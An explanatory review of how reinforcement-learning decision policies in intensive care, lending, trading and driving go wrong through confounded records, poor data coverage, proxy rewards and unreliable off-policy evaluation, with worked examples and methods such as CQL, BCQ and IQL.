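# Bias and error in decision policies learned by reinforcement learning in healthcare, finance and driving

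## What is a learned decision policy, and what counts as bias or error in one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the consequences of earlier choices to learn which action to take next. The rule it learns is called a policy, and it gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. Researchers have trained policies to dose drugs in intensive care, break up large share orders, set credit limits and steer cars. In most of these uses, the program makes a sequence of choices, and early choices affect the situations it faces later. In all of them, developers can't let a half-trained program learn by unrestricted trial and error on patients, borrowers or traffic. They instead train it on old records, in a simulator, or in a small and careful live trial, and much of what goes wrong later starts with this substitution.

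### One patient, two actions

Suppose a doctor checks an intensive care patient's blood pressure every four hours and finds it either low or normal. This reading is the state, the information the doctor has when choosing what to do. The doctor has two possible actions, giving a drug that raises blood pressure or waiting. Low pressure returns to normal by the next check 80 percent of the time with the drug and 30 percent of the time without it. Normal pressure stays normal 90 percent of the time either way. The reward is a score given after each action. It is 1 if the four-hour period began with normal pressure and 0 if it began with low pressure, minus 0.2 in either case if the doctor gave the drug, to account for side effects. The next reading is the next state. One patient's full sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

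Judged by the next reward alone, a doctor facing low pressure should wait, since waiting scores 0 and the drug scores −0.2. The drug pays off only afterwards. For this reason reinforcement learning works with the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues for one more step, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a check every four hours, the horizon is 10 steps, or 40 hours, and a complication a month later has practically no weight. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore involves a judgement about which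 harms count. Developers sometimes lower it on purpose because a shorter horizon makes the estimates less noisy, but it also tilts the policy towards short-term results.

The Q-function, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Nobody has to add up endless futures to find it, because the value of a choice now depends in a simple way on the values one step later. This is the Bellman equation, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give in a form equivalent to

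$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

The term $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. Each $s'$ is a state that might come next, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is its probability given the present state and action. Each $a'$ is an action available in that next state, and $\pi(a' \mid s')$ is the probability that the policy picks it. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. For the best possible policy, whose Q-function is $Q^*$, the average over the policy's next actions gives way to the best next action:

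$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Solving this equation for the invented patient, with $\gamma = 0.9$, gives values of 7.49 for the drug and 7.10 for waiting when the pressure is low. When it is normal, the values are 8.61 for the drug and 8.81 for waiting. The best policy is therefore to give the drug when the pressure is low and wait when it is normal. A computer can reach these values from any starting guess by repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side. Chen and colleagues prove that each pass shrinks the largest remaining error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

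All of that assumes $P$ is known, but in a hospital nobody knows it, so the program has to estimate $P$, or estimate $Q$ directly, from data. The equation also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single blood pressure reading doesn't, and neither does a full electronic record. Even the actions in the record are uncertain. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that an entry may record a doctor's order rather than a treatment the patient received.

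### How a policy differs from a predictor

A policy's choices determine which situations it faces next, whereas a model that predicts a patient's risk of death, accurate or not, does not change the next patient unless someone acts on its predictions. Zhao concludes that tests of a predictor should check whether it stays accurate in a new population, while tests of a policy should check whether it is accurate in the states that arise after it has changed the actions. Those states may have been rare under the old way of working.

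A log of past decisions can include every action many times and still miss most of the situations that a consistent policy would create. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a firm that offers each arriving customer one of six discounts, in a market where customers come to expect the discounts they have seen. In one log, the firm had picked discounts at random, so every discount appeared many times. The best candidate policy, which almost never discounted, spent 75 percent of its time at levels of customer expectation below the 1st percentile of that log.

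### Training without free experiment

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting data. With a simulator, the program can try any action in any state as often as it likes. In online learning it gathers data through its own choices as it goes along. In offline learning it gets a fixed set of records, made under somebody else's choices, and nothing more. ("Online" has nothing to do with the internet, and most online training happens inside simulators. In this section a live trial means online learning on real people or markets.)

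Treatment policies are mostly learned from fixed records of clinicians' decisions because, as Zhao says, unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. The way those clinicians chose treatments is called the behaviour policy, and the new policy can learn only from the choices they made.

Lenders also start from records, but theirs are incomplete. A bank sees whether an approved borrower repays, but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. This problem is central to *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026). A bank can explore by approving some applicants whom the model would turn down and seeing whether they repay, but it loses money on the bad loans. Randomising decisions can also harm applicants. A randomised policy may refuse someone whom the model expects to repay, or treat two similar applicants differently, which Lee and colleagues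 think could breach European non-discrimination law. Exploration can also be slow to help. In an earlier simulation that they cite, randomised lending policies overtook a fixed rule only after 50 rounds. They still argue against giving up on exploration, because a bank that assumes every rejected applicant would have defaulted never finds out where it is wrong.

A simulator is the natural place to train a driving policy, because the program has to crash many times before it learns not to. Gazi and colleagues describe a policy that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then raced it with no further learning. This example is somewhat favorable to the method, because the contest took place in the same game and there was hardly any gap between training and use, whereas a real street differs from every simulation of it.

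Trading policies can be developed using past records or simulators. Developers have plenty of market data, but an experimental order costs real money and can move the price. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (de Witt and Pakkanen, 2026) uses a simulator fitted to US shares to study execution, the task of trading a large order cheaply. Rawat describes an older execution study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues (2006), which trained and tested policies on a year and a half of Nasdaq order records, timed to the millisecond. Testing a policy on past market data is called backtesting.

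Live trials are feasible where a single action can do little harm. The usual tool is a bandit, an algorithm that chooses one action at a time and assumes the action won't affect the next situation. A contextual bandit also bases each choice on the current state. Because of this assumption, bandits don't need to plan ahead. They only have to balance exploration, trying an uncertain action to learn about it, and exploitation, taking the action that looks best so far. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that Gazi and colleagues use as their case study, decides whether to send someone a suggestion to take a walk. Even there, the room for experiment is small, because a person who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the app.

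### Four meanings of "bias" and "error"

People use "bias" and "error" for quite different faults, and fixing one may not fix another. *Bias in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of healthcare applications, groups the remedies into data management, algorithm design and clinical understanding of the finished policy. The example of the invented patient helps to distinguish the faults.

The policy may rest on a wrong value estimate. Suppose the doctors in the records withheld the drug mainly from patients who looked ready to recover anyway. Recovery after waiting will then seem more common than the true 30 percent. If that estimate rises above about 63 percent and everything else is correct, waiting has the higher value under the Bellman equation, and the learned policy leaves patients who needed the drug untreated. This is statistical bias, meaning that the estimate is wrong in a consistent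 direction. Its source here is confounding, because something outside the recorded state influenced both the action and the outcome. Estimates also go wrong where the data contain very few examples of an action, which researchers call extrapolation error.

The objective can also be wrong even when the values are right. If the example had no 0.2 penalty for side effects, the two actions would tie for a patient with normal pressure, and nothing would stop the policy from giving everyone the drug. Blood pressure is also only a stand-in for recovery. A measurable score used in place of the outcome people care about is called a proxy reward, and nearly every applied policy has one because the real outcome comes late or rarely. Zhao gives examples from medicine: mortality matters most but gives a sparse signal, a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early, and a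 reward for taking medicine ignores whether the medicine helps. In finance, *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025) describes a debt-recovery system whose reward came from another model's estimate of lifetime value, so an error in that model becomes part of the goal. Collecting more records does not fix a wrong reward. Zhao suggests varying the weights in the reward to see whether the policy changes. If a small change produces a very different policy, the objective is faulty and the study has no basis for calling any policy the best.

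A policy that is right where it was trained can also be wrong where it is used. In a ward where the drug from the example restores normal pressure only 35 percent of the time, waiting is the better choice, but a policy trained in the first ward would still give the drug. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift, and it can happen without any mistake by the developer. HeartSteps was used first with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then with people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later with people with obesity in the Southwest, and its designers revised it along the way. A policy can also cause a shift itself, as in Rawat's market.

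The last meaning of bias is the everyday one, unfair disparity, in which one group of people gets worse decisions or outcomes without a difference that justifies them. Any of the faults above can cause it if they affect some people more than others. A lender with few records on a group that banks used to exclude will be less sure about applicants from that group, and may refuse them for that reason alone. A policy that misjudges everyone equally is inaccurate but not unfair in this sense, and excellent average returns can hide poor results for a minority.

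### How far such policies are in use

Learned policies are hardly used in treatment at all. *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine*, a 2025 review, calls the models "still little deployed" and attributes this to, among other things, weak performance in new hospitals, the difficulty of fitting them into hospital computer systems, and doctors' scepticism. Zhao describes a literature with many policies learned from one or two intensive-care databases and few tests on actual care. Rawat's list of confirmed deployments across industries contains no healthcare system, which is a bit too strict, although the exceptions don't involve choosing drug doses for critically ill patients. Phone-based health programmes have put online learning into clinical trials, and *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, another 2025 review, reports a bandit that allocated COVID tests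 across Greek borders in the summer of 2020.

Finance is further along, though the public evidence is thin. Rawat found only a backtest in finance, but left most of the trading literature to other surveys and asked for documentation that banks seldom publish. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, a trade article, reports that the Canadian bank's Aiden algorithms already execute clients' share orders. They use reinforcement learning with neural networks and, according to Verdict, launched in 2020. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, evidently expects more such trading, since its *AI in Capital Markets* lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms among the risks.

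Automation is common in consumer credit, but reinforcement learning is much less so. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), in *More Credit, More Debt*, describe card issuers whose algorithms often raise customers' limits without being asked, but this does not require reinforcement learning. Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, tried reinforcement learning for adjusting credit limits at Advanzia Bank and say its adoption in banking "remains limited". The debt-recovery system is an exception. It went into production at a large financial institution, where it collected more money and gave lower average discounts than the established baselines.

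The general surveys contain little information about driving. Chen and colleagues and Gazi and colleagues both list autonomous driving among reinforcement learning's successes, but the only case Gazi and colleagues work through is the racing game, and Rawat leaves out robotics.

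## Why does a policy trained on limited data choose badly?

To pick the best action, a program needs a value for every action available, including those that nobody in the records ever took. It produces a number for these too, and nothing in the data can correct it. How much harm this extrapolation error does depends on coverage, meaning how fully the records contain the states and actions that the new policy would produce. Chen and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio:

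$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}$$

Here $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of time the best policy would spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $d^b(s,a)$ is the share of the records showing that pair. The ratio is 1 if the records match the best policy's behaviour exactly, and infinite if they lack a pair that the best policy uses. Pairs that the best policy never uses don't count, so a hospital database can omit thousands of bad treatments without harming the result, but one missing good treatment may be enough to spoil it.

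### An engine with one missing entry

Rawat illustrates this with a bus engine. Each period, a manager sees whether the engine has low or high mileage and decides whether to keep or replace it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine then moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and it stays at high mileage. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and always returns the mileage to low. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one.

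Suppose the records contain no replacement at high mileage. The program can still write down the Bellman equation for the other three pairs, but some of those equations depend on the missing value. Rawat sets it ten units too high, at 14.31 instead of 4.31, and solves the rest. Keeping a high-mileage engine leads to a state where the policy replaces it, so its value becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × 14.31 = 13.08, which is too high by 0.9 × 10 = 9. Keeping a low-mileage engine leads to high mileage half the time and back to low mileage the other half, so its error $e$ must satisfy $e = 0.9(0.5e + 0.5 \times 10)$, which gives 8.18. Replacing a low-mileage engine always leads to low mileage, so its value is too high by 0.9 × 8.18 = 7.36.

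| Mileage and action | In the records | True value | Fitted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| Low, replace | yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| High, keep | yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| High, replace | no | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

Developers often monitor training with the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the recorded data. Here this error is zero for every recorded pair, but every value is wrong by more than 7.

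This error is harmless because the manager still chooses to replace the worn engine, which is the best choice. But if the missing value were ten units too low instead of ten too high, the same equations would give −5.69 for replacing the engine at high mileage and −4.92 for keeping it. The manager would then run the worn engine for ever, which is worth 2.00 instead of 4.31.

Rawat found the same problem in a larger simulation, about how much capital to carry into the next period, with 4,795 possible state-action pairs. The data were 2,000 steps taken by the best policy itself, which kept returning to the same few situations and so covered only 11 pairs. One training method drove the Bellman error about 1,500 times lower than another did. Their values were equally far from the truth, and the policies derived from them matched the best action in only 6 to 8 percent of states. (This last test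 is rather harsh, since it counts every state equally, including those a good policy would seldom visit.)

### Why the maximum favours overrated actions

Wrong values would do less harm if the high ones and the low ones cancelled out. They don't, because the update for the best policy takes the largest of the next values. Among several actions of similar worth, the one with the largest estimate is usually one whose error is positive. Writing $\hat{Q}$ for the estimate and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over random errors,

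$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s,a)\right]$$

The difference between the two sides is maximisation bias, which Thrun and Schwartz described in 1993. It appears even if each estimate is right on average.

Whether the bias matters depends on how close the actions' values are. For the high-mileage engine, the value of replacing is only 0.231 higher than that of keeping. Rawat adds independent random errors to the two values and computes the bias. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the bias is practically zero. At 0.2 it is 14 percent of the gap between the values, and at 0.5 it is 0.18, or 78.6 percent of the gap. With errors that large, the worse action would look better about 37 percent of the time.

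More data may not help if some actions are still rarely tried. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose true average rewards are 1 and 0. The log contains one trial of the worse action, and the rest are of the better one. Each recorded reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the single trial of the worse action shows a reward of 1 or higher more than 15 percent of the time. The better action's recorded average falls below 1 half the time. A program that picks the action with the higher recorded average therefore loses at least 0.075 in reward per decision on average, however many records the log has.

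To reduce overestimation, van Hasselt proposed in 2010 keeping two separate estimates and using one to pick the action and the other to value it. Rawat reports that a version of this cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games. The method deals with noise but can do little about an action that is absent from the records, because neither estimate has any data on it.

Both kinds of error spread backwards through the Bellman update. An overrated action makes its state look good, which makes any action leading to that state look good, and so on back to the start. If each update overstates the value of the next state by $b$, the total excess $e$ settles where $e = \gamma(b + e)$, so

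$$e = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is nine times $b$. An equal excess everywhere would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but in practice the excess tends to be largest where the records are thinnest, which draws the policy towards the situations with the least evidence. Neural networks make the problem worse because they are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, as *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of the literature.

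Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the result in 2019. According to Rawat, they trained standard algorithms on a fixed dataset and got policies that did worse than the mediocre, half-trained policy that had produced the data. The gap widened as the dataset grew.

### Small mistakes in unfamiliar states

Errors also build up once the policy is in use. Suppose a steering policy has learned from careful drivers, who rarely let the car drift to the edge of the lane. A slight error takes the car off centre, where the policy had fewer examples to learn from and is more likely to make another error that takes the car further out.

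Errors can accumulate quickly when a policy doesn't recover from them. If a driving policy has a 1 percent chance at each step of slipping into an unfamiliar state and always recovers at once, a drive of 100 steps contains one bad step on average. If it never recovers, the drive contains about 37. Without recovery, and while the chance of a slip during the drive is small, the expected number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the drive's length, so a drive twice as long has about four times as many.

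Real policies fall somewhere between these cases, depending partly on whether the data include recoveries. Records of excellent drivers contain few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise on why expert-only data may be less useful for improving a policy than a mixture of expert and middling data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports an example from job scheduling, where several offline methods did best when trained on random schedules. The paper's own method had an error of 10.68 percent after training on random data and 13.06 percent after training on the output of a much better scheduler. Random schedules are easy to generate and harmless in a simulator, but no hospital could collect the equivalent.

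Another approach is to teach the policy to return to recorded states. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2024 method, SCAS, that does this using a learned model of what happens next.

For long sequences of decisions, the only remedy may be far more data. Zanette showed this in 2021 with branching problems in which only one path leads to the best outcome. A log that misses this path contains no information about it, and the number of records an offline method needs may grow as $2^H$ for a sequence of $H$ steps, which is about a million for 20 steps. Rawat explains that a program that could experiment would need far fewer.

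### BCQ, CQL and IQL

Most remedies treat an uncertain value as a low one, or avoid using it at all. The simplest version is the lower confidence bound, which Chen and colleagues apply to the problem with two actions. The program picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_a - \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the action's average recorded reward, $N_a$ the number of times it appears, $A$ the number of actions, and $\delta$ the chance of failure that the developer will accept. With 1,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.10 for the better action and 3.19 for the one tried once. The worse action would need a reward above 4 on its single trial to win, which has a probability of about 2 in 100,000. With enough data, the loss from this rule is very probably no more than $4\sqrt{C^*\log(4A/\delta)/N}$, where $N$ is the total number of records. The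 bound contains $C^*$, so it depends on coverage of the best action and hardly at all on how well the log covers the others.

Counting works only if the same state comes up repeatedly. No two patients have exactly the same readings, so practical methods need a substitute for the count.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy. It first fits a model of how the recorded decision-makers chose, written $\hat{\pi}_b$ here, and then considers only actions that this model makes reasonably likely. For a fixed list of actions, the rule is

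$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a:\ \hat{\pi}_b(a \mid s)\ \ge\ \kappa \max_{a'} \hat{\pi}_b(a' \mid s)} Q(s,a)$$

The threshold $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. If doctors gave treatment A to 60 percent of similar patients, B to 30 percent and C to 10 percent, a threshold of 0.3 sets the cut-off at 18 percent and rules out C. The same restriction applies to the maximum inside the Bellman update, which keeps C's doubtful value estimate from affecting the estimates for other states. However, BCQ can't discover a treatment that the doctors never used, even with unlimited records.

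Conservative Q-learning (CQL), published by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, leaves every action available but lowers the values of those with little support. It looks for the Q-function that minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

The averages run over the recorded data, and $y$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from the current estimates. The last term is therefore the ordinary Bellman error. The logarithm in the bracket is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest values, while the term after it raises the values of the recorded actions. The penalty's net effect on an action's value depends on the difference between how attractive the action looks and how often people chose it. It most reduces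 the values of actions that look excellent but hardly appear in the records. $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the policy's estimated average value in a state is no higher than the true value, but this does not hold for each action separately.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, never asks for the value of an unseen action in the first place. It learns a separate value $V(s)$ for each state by minimising

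$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u<0\}\right|\, u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{u<0\}$ equals 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.7$, the method gives a weight of 0.7 to recorded actions that are better than $V$ and 0.3 to those that are worse, so $V$ is above the average. If a state has two actions that appear equally often, worth 0 and 1, then $V$ is 0.7. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The Bellman update then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the recorded next state, without taking a maximum over actions.

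### How the methods fare now

Rawat compared these methods on a pricing problem in which a shop has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items and each method learns from 500 recorded selling seasons. Fitted Q-iteration, which applies the Bellman update without caution, earned 24.7 percent of the best possible return. Among the cautious methods, CQL earned 92.6 percent, BCQ 92.0 percent and IQL 91.8 percent. The comparison is a bit unfair because Rawat left a standard stabilising device out of fitted Q-iteration to make its failure plain. But behavioural cloning, which only imitates the recorded choices, earned more than all three cautious methods, at 96.8 percent. The recorded prices were already close to the best ones, so departing from them could gain little.

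The methods' results diverged when Rawat made 90 percent of the recorded prices random. CQL and IQL stayed near 92 percent, but BCQ fell to 25.6 percent because almost every price now passed its likelihood test, which made it effectively the same as fitted Q-iteration.

No method wins consistently in other recent comparisons. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods with their default settings and found IQL generally the more robust. CQL performed about as well overall and clearly better in two environments, but needed more computation. In the scheduling experiments of *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, IQL did not even beat the simple dispatching rules that had supplied some of the data.

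*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) reports a more worrying pattern in a warehouse control problem. Over five training runs, CQL raised the estimated long-run value by 23 percent on average, against about 10 percent for BCQ. But CQL's immediate reward fell by 114 percent on average, while BCQ's hardly changed. Individual CQL runs, which differed only in their random starting point, ranged from a gain of 17 percent to a loss of 226 percent. The lost reward could be a worthwhile trade for more reward later, but the 23 percent estimate came from another learned value function, which can suffer from the same errors.

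A cautious policy can also repeat poor treatment choices that are common in its data. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied records of diabetes and sepsis care. They note that poor choices can outnumber good ones in such records because of limited time, patients' preferences or uncertainty about what works. CQL then penalizes the rarer, better treatment, and the policy mostly recommends the common one. Patients who are rare in the records may be disadvantaged in a similar way. Nambiar and colleagues resampled the data so that rare treatments appeared more often, which weakens the penalty on them without changing what the records imply about their effects. Estimated health outcomes improved for both diseases, but the estimates came from old records, and the policies were not tested on patients.

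Published scores probably overstate how well offline reinforcement learning methods perform. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers often tune their settings by running many candidate policies live, without documenting how many. Offline learning is meant to avoid such trials, and a hospital could not run them. Rawat tried four values of CQL's $\alpha$, the largest 50 times the smallest, before choosing one, and warns that the right value can differ by orders of magnitude between problems. Jackson and colleagues also found that most of the methods they examined had been tested on only two families of simulated robot tasks, and that none performed well on every dataset. They propose counting the live trials each method needs, and offer two new methods that beat the established ones when those trials are counted.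 One of them, TD3-AWR, did no better than IQL against the dispatching rules in the scheduling study.

### What caution cannot repair

A cautious method can choose badly because the right action is missing from its data. Rawat gave CQL a log of the bus engine problem with forty records for each of three state-action pairs and none for replacement at high mileage. CQL valued that replacement at −2.78, when the true value is 4.31. Fitted Q-iteration left it at 0. Both methods valued keeping the worn engine at about 2.00, so both would keep it and earn less than half of what replacing it would bring. Any invented value above 2 for replacement would have led to the right decision, but only by luck. With such a log, a cautious method can at most stay with the actions the log supports or hand the decision to a person.

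These penalties also don't correct for confounding. In the invented intensive-care records, doctors withheld the drug from patients who were likely to recover anyway, which makes the recovery rate without the drug look too high. Thousands of records of both choices would give excellent coverage, so the penalty would shrink almost to nothing and the program would treat the inflated rate as more and more reliable.

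An error in the reward passes into the policy in the same way. If the reward leaves out side effects, staying close to what doctors did may limit the damage, since doctors do care about them, but this restrains the optimisation without correcting the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that when the program may choose any randomised policy, some change of policy will raise this proxy reward and lower the true return. The only exceptions are when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies alike, or when one of them is constant.

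### An agent that never proposed emergency treatment

Gaps in the starting data can persist through later training, even when the program is free to experiment. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this on MedGemma, a medical language model, using simulated patients with chest or abdominal complaints. The model could ask about 18 possible findings, losing 0.03 points per question, before committing to one of five actions. It first learned by imitating example dialogues. Reinforcement learning then had it make eight attempts at each case and strengthened whatever the better attempts had in common. This process can't reinforce an action that appears in none of the attempts.

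Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk case from the example dialogues, and the model trained on the rest never proposed emergency treatment. When they kept 30 percent of those cases, the model proposed it in 21 percent of its attempts. For each of the 14 high-risk patients in a test set of 200, at least one attempt in twelve came within 0.03 points of the ideal procedure. Its typical attempt on these patients was still poor, with an average score of −0.285, but the average of +0.337 over all patients hid this.

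They then tried to fix the milder case with two forms of reinforcement learning. One gave extra reward during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The other trained the asking and the deciding separately.

| Policy | Average score, all patients | Average score, high-risk patients | High-risk patients with a near-ideal attempt | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
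| After imitation only | +0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 |
| Extra credit for informative questions | +0.236 | +0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately | +0.292 | +0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 |

Both versions avoided the worst outcomes more often, but nearly lost the ability to follow the good procedure that the model had sometimes produced before. The version given extra credit for informative questions asked high-risk patients only 1.4 questions on average before deciding. The version trained separately asked people with harmless complaints so many questions that the share of them with a near-ideal attempt fell from 92 to 16 percent.

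These results come from a single training run on synthetic patients and include only 14 high-risk cases, so the exact figures could easily change. The complete absence of emergency treatment is harder to attribute to chance, since the model had seen no examples of the cases that call for it. Murphy and Saenz suggest adding examples of the missing cases, or balancing the data by risk, before reinforcement learning begins.

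## How is a policy judged before anyone uses it, and when does the estimate mislead?

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions that somebody else made to estimate the return a new policy would earn. Backtests do a similar job for trading policies. In healthcare, off-policy evaluation is usually the only test a policy gets. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 45 evaluated their policies on historical data alone. Testing a policy this way is harder than testing a predictor, because a predicted death can be checked against the record, but the record contains no outcome for a treatment the patient never received.

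### Reweighting old records

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 patients with low blood pressure, and a new policy would give it to all 100. Only the 20 treated patients provide evidence about the new policy, so importance sampling counts each of them five times. Over a longer stay it multiplies one such factor for every decision:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat{V}_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i$$

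Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, $G_i$ the return of trajectory $i$, $H$ its number of steps and $n$ the number of trajectories. The estimate is right on average if the doctors had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take, and if the probabilities $\pi_b$ are correct. Doctors don't record these probabilities, so developers estimate them with a model. There must also be no confounding, which means that patients who got different treatments in the same recorded state must have been otherwise alike.

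Even when all this holds, a few enormous weights can make the result very noisy. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat{V}_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This version is slightly biased in small samples, but its estimates vary much less and can't fall outside the range of returns in the records. However, an estimate can end up as the average of very few patients.

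### How the evidence disappears

Studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often divide 72 hours of care into 18 four-hour steps. If the new policy recommends exactly one action at each step, a trajectory gets zero weight as soon as the doctor does something else. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, independently at each step, the share of trajectories that match the policy throughout is $0.5^{18}$, or one in 262,144, so a database of 20,000 patients most likely contains none. If they choose it 90 percent of the time, about 15 percent do. The records are therefore most informative about policies that would change care very little.

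Developers often soften a policy by giving the other actions a small probability, which avoids zero weights but leaves very unequal ones. The effective sample size measures how much this costs:

$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

| Weights of four patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 1.7 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.06 |

Suppose there are two possible actions, doctors choose each half the time, and the new policy takes the recommended one 90 percent of the time. Each step multiplies the average squared weight by $0.9^2/0.5 + 0.1^2/0.5 = 1.64$. After 18 steps, the average squared weight is about 7,400, so 20,000 patients give an effective sample size of less than three.

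Real studies report similar figures. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 from 500 trajectories for their main policy, with one patient carrying two-thirds of the total weight. They had also capped the ratio at each step, which changed 47 percent of the ratios. Lee et al. judged the policy by another method and rightly note that the effective sample size doesn't measure that method's reliability. In a stroke registry, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found an effective sample size of 0.21 percent and ruled out importance sampling.

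A fairly large effective sample size doesn't prove that the records cover the policy's decisions. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 are critically ill. Doctors treat all 20, and ten die. They treat half of the other 80, and all 80 survive. To evaluate a policy of never treating anyone, weighted importance sampling gives the critical patients zero weight because doctors treated them all. It uses only the 40 untreated mild cases, which give an effective sample size of 40, and estimates survival at 100 percent, against 90 percent under the doctors.

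*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment* (2022) warns of this kind of misleading score. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues found that policies trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The data contained no untreated patients that ill, and the algorithm rated an untried action above treatments with known poor outcomes.

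### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the long product of ratios by learning the new policy's Q-function from the records. It starts with a guess $Q_0$ and repeatedly fits a new function to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a') - f(s,a)\right)^2$$

The final estimate is the policy's average value over the states in which the recorded trajectories begin. FQE does not need a model of the doctors' choices, but it does need a function $f$ flexible enough to represent the true values, a state that contains everything relevant, and records of the actions the policy would take. In the bus engine log with no replacement at high mileage, FQE would still produce a value for a policy of replacing worn engines, but that value would depend on an estimate for high-mileage replacement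 that no record supports. FQE has no warning sign for this problem comparable to a collapsing effective sample size.

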